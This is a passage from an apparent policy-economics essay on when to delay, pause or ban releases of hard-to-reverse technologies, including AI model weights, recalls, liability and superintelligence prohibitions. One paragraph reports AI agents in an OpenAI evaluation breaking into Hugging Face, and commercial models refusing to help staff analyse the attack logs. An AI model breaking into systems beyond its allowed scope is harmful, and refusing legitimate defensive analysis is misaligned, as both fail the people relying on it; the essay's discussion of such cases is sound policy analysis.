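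With Commey's λ of 0.95, and illustrative values of 2 for μ (an average of six months to deploy) and half a year for τ, the defenders have about a 52 percent chance of being ready first. The attackers have a 25 percent chance of being ready first, and there is a 23 percent chance that the developer publishes the model before either side is ready.

| Average time defenders need | Six-month window | One-year window | No time limit |
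|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 32% | 44% | 51% |
| Six months | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| Three months | 74% | 80% | 81% |

Making defenders faster helps more than giving them more time. Starting from the 52 percent case, doubling the window raises the chance to 64 percent, while halving the time defenders need raises it to 74 percent. Commey therefore recommends tying public release to milestones such as tested patches rather than to a fixed date.

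Attackers may also be faster than Commey assumes. If they need only six months on average, the 52 percent drops to 43 percent. Six months is within the range of estimates for how far open models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity, but Commey warns that this lag is not the same as the time an attacker needs. An attacker may steal a model before anyone publishes an equally capable one, or may be unable to run the published one.

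In this model, the window is valuable because it gives time to build defences. Its value is not quasi-option value, because nobody is waiting to learn whether the AI system is harmful. A developer might also learn something from the chosen defenders, but that would be a separate benefit.

### How much the ranking depends on the numbers

Commey compares four policies: permanent restriction, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each open release carries a one-time loss because nobody can recall the copies. Commey sets it at 0.38 with safeguards and 0.52 with minimal restrictions, in the model's own units of welfare. Permanent restriction carries no such loss, and a defender-first window delays the 0.38 loss until the developer publishes the weights.

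| Policy | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | −1.067 |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 |
| Permanent restriction | −1.459 |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 |

The window does only slightly better than an immediate release with safeguards, and this advantage depends on the assumed size of the one-time loss, which is the hardest quantity to measure. If the loss were about 0.28 instead of 0.38, and the window stayed the same length, the two options would be about equal. The loss would have to reach about 0.73 for permanent restriction to do as well as immediate release with safeguards.

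Commey tested 2,048 combinations of the main inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 44 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31 percent, permanent restriction in 18 percent and minimally restricted weights in 7 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges tested. Permanent restriction's share fell to 8 percent with narrower ranges and rose to 32 percent with wider ones. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which facts a developer needs than for choosing a policy.

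### Defences that miss people

A countermeasure that works well for those who have it may still leave many people exposed. Suppose the free defence in the two-period example, which removes 65 percent of the loss, reaches only half of the people at risk. It then removes 32.5 percent of the loss overall, so *U* is 67.5 and waiting is better. The defence would have to reach at least 12 in 13 of the people at risk to justify an immediate release.

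Even this assumes that attackers do not change their plans. If criminals who find a bank well defended move on to a badly defended clinic, protecting half of the targets may barely reduce the total harm, and the clinic is worse off than if nobody had been protected.

The same problem affects a defender-first window. Commey assumes that the chosen defenders provide 48 percent of the defensive reach of a public release. With a 52 percent chance that they are ready in time, a six-month window gives, on average, only a quarter of the full reach before anyone else has the model.

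Publishing the weights does not make access equal either. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a hospital could be free to download the model but unable to run it. When Commey allowed for delays between downloading a model and using it well, an immediate release with safeguards did better than the window only if defenders put the model to use sooner than capable attackers did. Subsidising the hospital's computing or software repairs could therefore matter more than releasing the model earlier.

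### Defences that fail together

A defence that reaches people unequally leaves some of them exposed all the time, and a shared weakness can expose everyone at once. If a defence reaches everyone but might fail completely, releasing now is better than waiting only if the chance of failure is below one in 13, or about 8 percent.

A second layer of defence can help a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. If each layer fails 20 percent of the time, and either one working is enough to cut the loss to 35, both fail only 4 percent of the time. *U* is then 37.6, and the planner can release the technology. But if half of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, both fail about 11 percent of the time. *U* rises to 42.2, so the planner should wait, although each layer is as reliable as before.

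Some genetic countermeasures work by cutting the drive's Cas9 gene. Taxiarchi and colleagues note that this gene might mutate so that Cas9 still works but the countermeasure can no longer cut the gene. Releasing more of the same countermeasure would not help against the mutated drive.

Something similar happened in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face. As Commey recounts, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. They first tried leading commercial models, but these refused because their safeguards treated the real attack commands in the requests as an attempt to cause harm. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model they ran on their own computers.

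This incident shows that a second hosted model may be a poor backup if its safeguards block the same requests. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a tested model of one's own in reserve. One incident does not show that open models make people safer overall, and Commey does not claim that a public release would have prevented the attack.

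## Will society use its power to reverse a release?

A recall or a countermeasure reduces harm only if somebody uses it. A government may have the legal power and the money to withdraw a harmful technology but leave it in place because its makers and users object or officials want better evidence. Doubt about whether the government will act raises the expected unrecoverable loss *U*, just as doubt about whether a recall is possible does. In the two-period example, the planner should release at once only if the chance of the government ordering the recall is above six in seven.

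### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today the pollution is obvious, but changing cars would also mean changing the many things that depend on them.

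The dilemma is a problem for both choices in the waiting rule. If harms appear only in use, a planner learns nothing by waiting. Releasing the technology reveals the harms, but *U* may have grown by then.

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to forecast harms and recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. Nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle were among the examples. A country that builds many small power plants can drop a bad design after the first few, but it gives up some economies of scale.

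Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it to pay for while the harms are unknown. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. The limit on what reversibility is worth partly addresses this objection. For a planner who can wait for news, the limit is the first-period benefit, which the planner can estimate without knowing the harm. But if the harm appears only in use, the limit is the expected loss, which nobody knows. Croy's own proposal, more modest than Collingridge's, is that at least some versions of a technology under development should be easy to correct.

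Societies have also controlled technology better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that rich democracies have controlled many technological risks since the 1970s. Often the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory emits a known pollutant. Supporters of regulation tend to fail in their first attempt or two, then succeed as the harm grows and controls become cheaper. Estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, after the government tightened controls.

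Those controls made coal plants cleaner without removing them, so they are better evidence for countermeasures than for recall. According to the article, late control also counts as success only if natural systems don't suddenly collapse in the meantime. The article finds control harder when a technology does harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people respond to it, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

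### How a technology becomes locked in

Society often loses more by reversing a release later, because a technology becomes more useful as more people use it. Engineers improve it, repair shops stock its parts, and other companies make products that work with it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, and in the 1980s W. Brian Arthur showed how it can lock a market into one technology, perhaps by chance.

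Suppose buyers choose one at a time between technologies A and B. Half prefer A by 5 points and half prefer B by 5 points, but each earlier user of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Once A is ahead by more than 5 users, even people who prefer B choose A, so its lead keeps growing. If A is 50 users ahead, a newcomer who prefers B will still choose A unless A does that person more than 45 points of harm, and harm to other people doesn't affect the choice.

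The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists were stuck with it because they had learned it and offices had bought it, even though August Dvorak's rival layout was faster. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in speed soon repaid the cost of retraining. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the Navy study was badly designed and that Dvorak may have been involved in it. They cited a 1956 government test that found no advantage in retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard.

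The dispute is about whether lock-in kept people using a worse product, not whether switching is hard. If QWERTY is about as good as its rival, its survival isn't evidence of a mistake. But even a keyboard that did serious harm would be hard to replace once everyone had learned to type on it.

Lock-in may have made nuclear power less safe. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) draws on the economist Robin Cowan's history of reactor design. Heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water ones and were probably safer. But the United States developed light-water reactors for submarines, and private companies then used the same design in power stations. By the time safety became a major public concern, the alternatives had fallen behind in development.

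### How delay uses up the chance to reverse

Suppose the recall in the two-period example costs 10 on the day of release, and the cost doubles each period as the technology spreads. The recall can recover at most 80 of the loss of 100. The early benefit totals 4, however long it takes to detect the harm.

| Doublings before the recall | Cost of the recall | *U* | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
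| None | 10 | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| One | 20 | 40 | 18 | 18 |
| Two | 40 | 60 | 16 | 18 |
| Three | 80 | 100 | 12 | 18 |

One doubling brings *U* to the break-even value of 40, and with two, waiting is better. After three, the recall costs as much as the harm it prevents, so the release is in effect permanent, although the government still has the power to reverse it. (If the technology brought another 4 with each further doubling, two doublings would not be enough to justify waiting, because the benefit of 8 would exceed the expected loss of 6.)

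Whether society will reverse a release depends on how fast the cost of reversal grows compared with how fast people act. Medicines launched after 1960 and later withdrawn took a median of ten years to reach their first withdrawal, so a planner who expected a similar delay could accept a reversal cost that doubles at most once per decade.

The delay includes both the time it takes to notice the harm and the time officials take to decide. If the cost of a recall has already doubled by the time the first warning arrives, any further hesitation makes the release a worse choice than delaying it would have been. The government may therefore have to act before it is sure. Suppose a recall costs 20 today and will cost 40 next period, when the evidence will be conclusive. Recalling today costs 20, plus either 20 in unrecoverable harm or 20 in lost benefit from a good technology, for a total of 40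 either way. Waiting until next period costs 60 if the technology is harmful and nothing if it is good. The government should recall today if the chance of harm is above two in three. If the cost of a recall were not rising, it should always wait for the conclusive evidence.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A government can require approval before a release, order a withdrawal afterwards, or make the firm pay for any harm. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models how these tools work together. In the model, a firm pays for tests before release and learns more once its product is in use. As evidence comes in, everyone revises the probability that the product is good. An ideal planner would set three thresholds for that probability. The planner might, for instance, give up on the product at 30 percent, release it at 80 percent, and withdraw it if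 the probability later falls to 50 percent.

Without regulation, the firm in this model would release its product at once and never withdraw it, because it earns the same profit from a harmful product as from a good one. Approval sets the level for release, and a withdrawal power sets the level for withdrawal. Under liability, the firm pays for as long as a harmful product stays on the market, which affects all three decisions.

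The best combination depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm. If others gain little, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal at the planner's levels and use liability to discourage the firm from testing unpromising products for too long. If others gain a lot, as they do from a vaccine, liability would make the firm give up too soon, so the regulator should drop it and make the standards for approval and withdrawal more lenient.

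Henry and colleagues compare this with aircraft regulation, where approval is fairly lenient and manufacturers face large claims after a crash. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground planes but rarely does. It did ground the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1979 and later the Boeing 737 MAX, which neither the manufacturers nor the airlines had withdrawn voluntarily.

In this model, everyone sees the test results, but in practice firms often know more than regulators. When the European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it relied partly on the view that matching the two services' user accounts would be too difficult. That view was wrong, and the Commission later fined Facebook for supplying inaccurate information. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) use the case in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* to study approvals that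 a regulator can later reverse at a cost.

A regulator may be able to infer hidden harm from a firm's behaviour. Suppose two companies merge and only they know whether the merger made them more efficient. An efficient firm can afford to keep its prices low for a while to avoid a breakup, but an inefficient one can't. In the best case, the regulator breaks up exactly the mergers it would have broken up with full information, and customers get lower prices in the meantime. This inference fails when the most harmful firms also earn the most, because they have the most to gain from appearing harmless. A company that profits from an addictive product would be an example. The regulator then needs its own evidence, which is a reason to rely more on tests before approval.

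A firm can also deliberately make reversal more expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that, under fairly general conditions, a firm facing possible reversal will make it costlier than is best for society. They suggest that Facebook did this by integrating WhatsApp with its other services. The US Federal Trade Commission, which had also allowed the purchase, sued in 2020 to undo it and lost in November 2025. The case shows that an attempt to reverse a decision can fail in court more than a decade later, but it doesn't show that integration blocked the breakup, because the judge found that the company did not currently hold a monopoly.

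### When damages are not enough

Gans is more favourable to liability. The model has two competing technologies, and people learn whether a technology is harmful mainly by using it. Liability does at least as well as a tax on harmful technology, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research. Gans assumes that the government can tax only harm that has already been discovered, while a firm facing liability has to consider harm it suspects. The firm can also adjust to how well the technology turns out, since further research might make even a harmful technology worth using.

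The difference from Henry and colleagues comes partly from who benefits. In their model, full liability discourages useful work because the firm pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. In Gans's model, those who pay the damages also receive the benefit.

Gans's ranking applies when the harm is moderate, meaning that the technology is worth using after two improvements but not after one. If the harm is larger, the case for prohibition is stronger. Gans adds that policymakers who discover a harm may be unable to make people give up the technology, which would make adoption irreversible in practice.

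Liability also works less well if a firm cannot pay for the harm. Suppose a firm in the two-period example receives all the technology's benefits and must pay for all its harm. If it can pay 100, a permanent release is worth 12 to it and waiting is worth 18, so it waits. If it can pay at most 25, its expected damages are only 2.5, so the release is worth 19.5 to the firm but still only 12 to society. Liability makes the firm wait only if it can pay at least 40.

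The same firm would have little reason to carry out a recall. It would owe 10 for the original recall and 20 for the remaining harm, or 100 without a recall. Either total is more than it has, so it would lose everything in both cases, and the harm would continue unless somebody else paid for the recall.

Firms can also escape liability if victims can't prove what caused their injury, or if the harm appears after the firm has closed. Henry and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when firms can escape lawsuits, combining liability with approval rules works better than liability alone. Approval doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay later, so it is most useful for harms that are very large or slow to appear.

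### Does a remedy encourage bolder releases?

People may take more risks when they know a remedy exists, an effect called risk compensation. Some of this is sensible. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that a regulator should sometimes approve an activity that looks harmful on average, if the activity is easy to undo and the regulator will learn from it. But people may take more risk than the remedy justifies. In the two-period example, the recall cuts the expected loss from 10 to 3. If developers respond by skipping tests and the chance of harm rises from one in ten to more than one in three, the expected loss rises above the original 10.

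Evidence from road safety is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety standards had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove less carefully and killed more pedestrians. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that laws requiring seat belts had reduced deaths overall, and saw no significant sign that drivers had become more dangerous to others.

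A similar worry about geoengineering is that the prospect of cooling the planet artificially will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Christine Merk and colleagues tested this in an experiment with more than 650 people in Germany, published in 2016. People who learned about a plan to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere bought no fewer carbon offsets than others did. But the participants were individuals spending small sums, with no product to sell, so a company deciding whether to release a profitable technology may behave differently.

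Theory gives more reason for concern about companies. Henry and colleagues compare a withdrawal order with liability that would make the firm withdraw at the same point. In their main case, the firm releases on weaker evidence if it faces only the withdrawal order, because it keeps what it earned before the order.

In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) found that good regulation after release can also stop firms from looking for harm beforehand. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers, and the regulator can act only once the product is on sale. If the expected harm is moderate, an efficient regulator allows the product unless somebody proves that it is harmful, so finding harm only exposes the firm to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator tries to ban the product unless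 the size of the harm is known. A firm could avoid the ban by measuring the harm, but the efficient fine would then take all its profit, so it again does better not to investigate.

To give firms a reason to investigate, the government has to accept somewhat worse decisions later. It could cap fines when the expected harm is large, or let the regulator ban a product without proof when the expected harm is small. Figueroa and colleagues also allow for bans that fail because of politics or the courts. A firm that expects a ban to fail has less to fear from an unproven danger.

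### Making reversal credible

A government can make a later reversal more likely by preparing for it before the release. The simplest step is to monitor for harm. If the cost of a recall doubles each period, detecting the harm before the first doubling rather than after it lowers *U* from 40 to 30. Earlier detection is worth only 1 to a planner who could wait instead, so an expensive monitoring system may not pay for itself. Monitoring is worth more if the harm appears only when the technology is in use, because waiting is then a poor alternative.

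A bond ensures that money for a recall is available even if the firm goes bankrupt. The firm deposits the money before the release and gets it back if the technology proves safe. The bond has to cover the recall's cost at the time it happens. If a recall would cost 10 at release, a bond of 10 would pay for only half of it after the cost doubles once and a quarter after it doubles twice. Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to post bonds for restoring the land they mine. Some states let large companies rely on a promise backed by their own finances instead, but several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

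Funding does not guarantee a decision to reverse a release. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that the company ran a further trial. The trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. With an automatic trigger, a product would leave the market when a trial failed unless the regulator decided to keep it.

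A trigger can go off by mistake. Suppose it would cause a recall after one doubling, while officials without it would take two. The trigger then saves 20 if the technology is harmful, or 2 on average across harmful and good technologies. If it goes off for a good technology, society wastes 20 on the recall and loses the later benefit of 20. The trigger is better than slow officials only if it goes off for fewer than about one in 18 good technologies. It therefore needs a clear measure of harm, such as a failed trial, and works poorly when harms are vague or disputed.

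A recall plan should also specify who will carry out the recall, and it should prevent the firm from making the recall harder. For example, a regulator that approves a merger could require the companies to keep their computer systems separate until it has reviewed the results.

The threat of reversal can also discourage useful releases. Suppose a firm expects a profit of 1 before any recall, and has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay 20 for one. It expects to lose 1, so it will not release the technology even if the public would gain a great deal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that the government could keep its power to reverse releases and compensate the firm when it uses that power. In this example, a payment of 10 would let the firm expect to break even, and would also give it less reason to fight the recall.

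Such payments conflict with liability, because a firm that receives money when its product fails has less reason to prevent the failure. One compromise would be to pay only firms that find and report the harm themselves. That would also give firms a reason to look for harm, which Figueroa and colleagues found they lack under otherwise efficient regulation.

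## When does partial reversibility favour a pause over a ban?

A government that doubts its power to reverse a release may prohibit the technology instead. It must then decide whether the prohibition will end on a set date (a pause), end when a stated test is met (a conditional prohibition) or have no planned end (a ban). In the two-period example, a pause and a conditional prohibition were each worth 18 and a ban was worth 0, but the example assumed that the truth would always be known by the time the pause ended. In practice, some doubt often remains when a pause ends.

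### How much doubt is acceptable?

Let *ε* be the probability of harm that remains when a pause is due to end, and suppose that nobody expects further news before people start using the technology. If it then proves harmful, people notice in time to respond, so a harmful release costs the unrecoverable loss *U*. A good technology brings the later benefit *G*. Releasing is therefore worth

(1 − *ε*)*G* − *εU*,

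and continuing the prohibition is worth 0. The government should keep the prohibition while *ε* is above *G*/(*G* + *U*). The table compares this limit, with *G* at 20, to the one from the waiting rule.

| Unrecoverable loss *U* | If news is coming, wait when the chance of harm is above | If no news is coming, release when the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (reliable recall) | 13% | 40% |
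| 100 (permanent release) | 4% | 17% |
| 2,010 (catastrophic loss, reliable recall) | 0.2% | 1% |

A good recall raises both limits. The risk must be larger to justify waiting at all, and weaker evidence is enough for the government to stop waiting.

The second limit is higher than the first. For example, a government that puts the chance of harm at 10 percent and *U* at 100 should start a pause if it expects to learn whether the technology is harmful. If the pause ends and nobody has learned anything or expects to, it should release the technology, even though the chance of harm is still 10 percent. If *U* is 2,010, it should keep the ban at 10 percent even with no prospect of learning more.

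The government may also think that another period of waiting might settle the question. If the chance of that is *k*, and renewing the pause means giving up a benefit *b* again, renewal beats an otherwise worthwhile release when *kεU* is greater than *b*. With *b* at 4, *ε* at 10 percent and *U* at 100, the chance of an answer must be above 40 percent. With the reliable recall, *U* is 30 and the expected loss *εU* is only 3, so renewal is not worthwhile even if an answer is certain.

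The later benefit *G* affects when to stop waiting, though it did not affect the decision to start. If *G* doubles to 40, the limit for a permanent release rises from 17 to 29 percent. A developer's claim that a technology will do great good is therefore a reason to end a pause on weaker evidence, but not a reason to avoid pausing.

The higher limits also depend on somebody watching for harm after the release. If nobody would notice the harm until it was complete, a recall would be useless, *U* would be 100 again, and the limit would drop from 40 to 17 percent.

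Suppose the government initially thinks that harm is as likely as not, and has a test that good technologies always pass and some harmful ones fail. With the reliable recall, a pass justifies release if the test catches at least a third of harmful technologies. For a permanent release, the test must catch at least 80 percent, or 99 percent when *U* is 2,010. A safety test that is adequate for a model hosted by its developer may therefore not be adequate for releasing the same model with open weights.

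### Comparing the five choices

In this example, the chance of harm is again 10 percent, and waiting one period has only a 50 percent chance of revealing whether the technology is harmful. A staged release to a tenth of users has a 75 percent chance, because use provides information that tests do not. If waiting reveals nothing, the pause lapses and the developer releases the technology, whereas the conditional prohibition stays in force.

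| Choice | *U* = 30 | *U* = 100 | *U* = 2,010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 19 | 12 | −179 |
| Staged release | 17.4 | 15.2 | −5.8 |
| Pause that lapses without news | 16.5 | 13 | −82.5 |
| Conditional prohibition | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best choice changes from release to staged release to conditional prohibition as the unrecoverable loss grows. The staged release does well in the middle column because it stays small and provides more information than waiting. If it provided no more information than laboratory work, it would be worth 12.9, slightly less than the pause. A pause is also better when a small release might spread.

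A pause and a conditional prohibition differ here only if the news does not arrive, in which case the pause lapses and the prohibition stays in force. With a 10 percent chance of harm, letting the pause lapse is better if *U* is below 180, and keeping the prohibition is better if *U* is above 180. For a loss of 10,000 and a recall that costs 10, the recall would have to remove at least 98.3 percent of the harm for a lapse to be the better default. A government that reliably reviewed the evidence on the last day could use either instrument, since it could renew the pause or lift the prohibition as needed.

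In this table, and in the model generally, a ban never does better than a conditional prohibition. A government that has promised to consider evidence can still refuse if the evidence is too weak, which gives it the same 0 as a ban. If strong evidence arrives, it gains. The two policies are equal only when no attainable evidence could bring the chance of harm below the limit.

### Reasons to ban anyway

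This result assumes that whoever lifts the prohibition will judge the evidence correctly and want what is best for the public. A later government might misread a test, or the industry might capture the agency that runs it. If everything else is as in the original example, a conditional prohibition that wrongly lets through a fraction *f* of harmful technologies is worth 18 − 0.1*fU*. When *U* is 2,010, the ban is better once *f* exceeds about 9 percent. When *U* is 100, the conditional prohibition is better even if the test lets every harmful technology through. Fear of future mistakes is therefore a good reason for a ban only when the possible loss is very large and mostly irreversible.

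A later government can also repeal a ban. Take the catastrophic case again, and suppose an industry lobby has the same chance of getting a ban repealed as of getting a conditional prohibition lifted without evidence. The conditional prohibition is then better however strong the lobby is, because it at least allows a good technology through when the lobby fails. If the lobby succeeds against the conditional prohibition 30 percent of the time and against the ban only 10 percent of the time, the ban is worth −18.3 and the conditional prohibition −42.3. The case for the ban thus requires that it be much harder to overturn, perhaps because it is part of a treaty or a constitution. But a ban that is hard to overturn is also hard to correct if it was a mistake. (Whether a permanent ban wrongs later generations, who might have wanted the technology, is an ethical question that remains open.)

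A deadlocked or busy legislature may also fail to renew a pause, and the technology then goes on sale although nobody has decided that it should. This is why the pause does so badly in the last column. This risk is a good reason to avoid a pause when a release would be hard to reverse, but it does not favour a ban, since a conditional prohibition also continues by default. A conditional prohibition can instead outlive its purpose because nobody has the job of deciding whether the technology has met the test. An even chance of this in the original example would reduce the value of a conditional prohibition from 18 to 9. A law can reduce both risks by setting a date for a decision and keeping the prohibition in force until somebody makes it.

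Sometimes the evidence needed to lift a conditional prohibition may be unobtainable. If a harm appears only when millions of people use a technology, a prohibition prevents the use that would reveal it. The conditional prohibition is then effectively a ban, and calling it one might be more honest. Firms would stop paying for tests that could not succeed, and researchers would look for substitutes. But it is hard to know that no evidence could ever be enough. Researchers may invent a better test, or learn something useful from contained trials or a similar technology. A conditional prohibition leaves room for such discoveries, while a ban that also stops research makes them less likely.

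A ban can also be easier to enforce than a rule with exceptions. If every sale is illegal, an inspector who finds the product has found an offence. The Environmental Protection Agency learned how hard exceptions are to enforce when it approved StarLink corn for animals but not for people. A conditional prohibition has the same advantage as a ban if it forbids every sale until the government lifts it. Allowing trials in the meantime would make enforcement harder, because inspectors would have to tell a trial from a sale.

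### Stopping a technology can be hard to undo

The model also leaves out the lasting costs of restraint. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) examined two irreversibilities in pollution policy. Lasting damage favours acting early, while the policy's sunk (unrecoverable) costs favour waiting. An ordinary cost-benefit test ignores both, so relying on it may mean acting too late or too early.

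In one example, factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2 percent of what has built up disperses each year. Stopping the emissions has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but the damage may rise or fall unpredictably. Under an ordinary test, the government would stop the emissions once yearly damage reached $16 a ton. Pindyck finds that it should wait until the damage reaches $32, because the damage might fall after the money is spent.

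The more reversible the pollution, the longer the government should wait. By the same formula, the $32 threshold would drop to about $21 if the pollutant never dispersed, and rise to about $75 if a tenth of it dispersed each year. In a second version, the damage from a given amount of pollution is known, but the amount varies unpredictably. In that case, the government should act once pollution reaches about 6.7 million tons if it is permanent, or about 13 million tons if 2 percent disperses each year.

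When governments can also choose how much to restrict, uncertainty delays the policy and makes it stricter when it comes. In a third version with slightly different costs, a government sure about future damage would begin with a tiny cut in emissions at $12 a ton. With modest uncertainty, it should wait until $17 and then cut emissions by nearly two-thirds at once.

Pommeret and Prieur note that lasting damage creates no option value in Pindyck's framework. In the first example, the government waits until damage reaches twice the ordinary threshold, however slowly the pollutant disperses. Slow dispersal lowers the ordinary threshold because each ton does harm for longer. Their own model gives both irreversibilities an option value, and the balance between them depends on the cost of the policy. If controlling pollution is cheap, the prospect of doing so later encourages more pollution now,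 but if it is expensive, the government is less likely to act later, and the fear of lasting damage leads to less pollution.

Stopping an activity is also only partly reversible. When a government bans a technology, engineers find other work, investors write off their money, and patients who needed a treatment may die before it becomes legal. Lost skills would make a wrongly suppressed medicine hard to revive, just as they would make a dismantled nuclear arsenal hard to rebuild.

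Suppose each period of prohibition reduces *G*, the later benefit of a good technology, by a fifth. With *U* at 100, the chance of harm at which the government should lift the prohibition starts at 17 percent, then falls to 14, 11 and 9 percent over the next three periods.

A government that still puts the risk at 10 percent should release the technology after two periods but not after three, even though it has learned nothing new about the danger, because by then the prohibition has destroyed much of the potential benefit. A prohibition that began as temporary may therefore become worth keeping. This loss of benefit also makes waiting less worthwhile at the start.

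A pause is likely to do less of this damage than a ban. A firm that expects to resume work in two years may keep its best engineers, while one facing a permanent ban will probably let them go. Stopping a technology before anyone has built factories for it also wastes much less than closing the factories later.

Pindyck admits that treating all the costs of a policy as sunk "may be extreme". Some engineers can return, and a company may be able to use its laboratory for something else. Sunk costs are also a weaker reason for delay if the policy can be temporary. Pindyck cites Kolstad's finding that temporary cuts in greenhouse gases do better than permanent ones.

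### Why prohibitions tend to last

Changing a policy can require a campaign, a vote and new work for the agencies that carry it out. These hurdles can keep a policy in place after the evidence has changed. The economists Jinhua Zhao and Catherine Kling discussed this as "policy persistence" in a 2003 article.

Suppose imposing or lifting a prohibition causes a loss of 5. With *U* at 100 and no further information expected, a government without a prohibition should introduce one only if the chance of harm is above (20 + 5)/120, or 21 percent. A government that already has one should lift it only if the chance is below (20 − 5)/120, or 12.5 percent. Between those figures, each should keep its current policy. Two countries that both put the risk at 15 percent could therefore reasonably have opposite laws if one started with a prohibition and the other did not.

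A pause ends without a vote, so the government avoids the effort of lifting a prohibition, though renewing the pause may take effort. A pause therefore suits a government that will probably want to allow the technology soon. If the government expects to need the prohibition for decades, repeated renewals take more effort and give opponents regular chances to block one. A single conditional prohibition would then be easier to maintain.

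### When the benefits last too

Some benefits of an early release are as permanent as the harms people fear. Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist whose work on postponing genetically modified crops is cited in the OECD manual, has made this point about crops that need less pesticide. Spraying can permanently injure farm workers and wildlife, so approving such a crop early prevents harm that a later approval could not undo.

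One test case is the European Union, whose governments informally stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998. In 2004, Matty Demont, Wesseler and Eric Tollens estimated that the halt on sugar beet engineered to tolerate a weedkiller cost farmers and others about €169 million a year in private benefits. The halt was still justified if the average household valued avoiding the possible irreversible harm at about €1 a year or more, though reasonable people could disagree about whether households did.

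Lasting benefits can change the decision in the two-period example. If releasing the technology early also prevented permanent damage worth 7, the benefit lost by waiting would rise from 4 to 11. That is more than the expected loss of 10, so even a permanent release should go ahead at once.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

Two proposals from 2025 had quite different conditions for ending a prohibition. The first was the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They want it "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent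 Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

This is a conditional prohibition, though its supporters disagree about how to describe it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. They may disagree about more than wording. Yoshua Bengio, another AI scientist who signed, spoke of what researchers must find out to advance safely towards superintelligence. Other signatories called superintelligence completely unnecessary, which is an argument for never building it.

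Of the two conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus is evidence about the probability of harm, while public support concerns consent, which people could reasonably withhold even if the technology were safe. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The statement does not specify how broad the consensus must be or who would decide that it exists. Its wording, "not lifted before," also leaves open whether governments would have to lift the prohibition once both conditions were met.

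*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes what such a prohibition might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training new AI models with more than 10^24 calculations and requires approval for training runs above 10^22. Inspectors would track the specialised chips that training needs. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, leading chips of 2025 that together cost about $500,000, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

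These limits are precise enough for inspectors to enforce, though the condition for lifting them may be vague. The limit on training would also stop people from making new models as large as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, which took four to five times as much computation as the limit allows. Existing models would stay in use. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they would let the coalition change it.

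They think the prohibition might last for decades and accept that it would do serious harm. People would lose useful AI capabilities, companies and investors would lose money, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments might gain authoritarian powers. In Pindyck's terms, many of these are sunk costs. A short pause by one country would do less harm but achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

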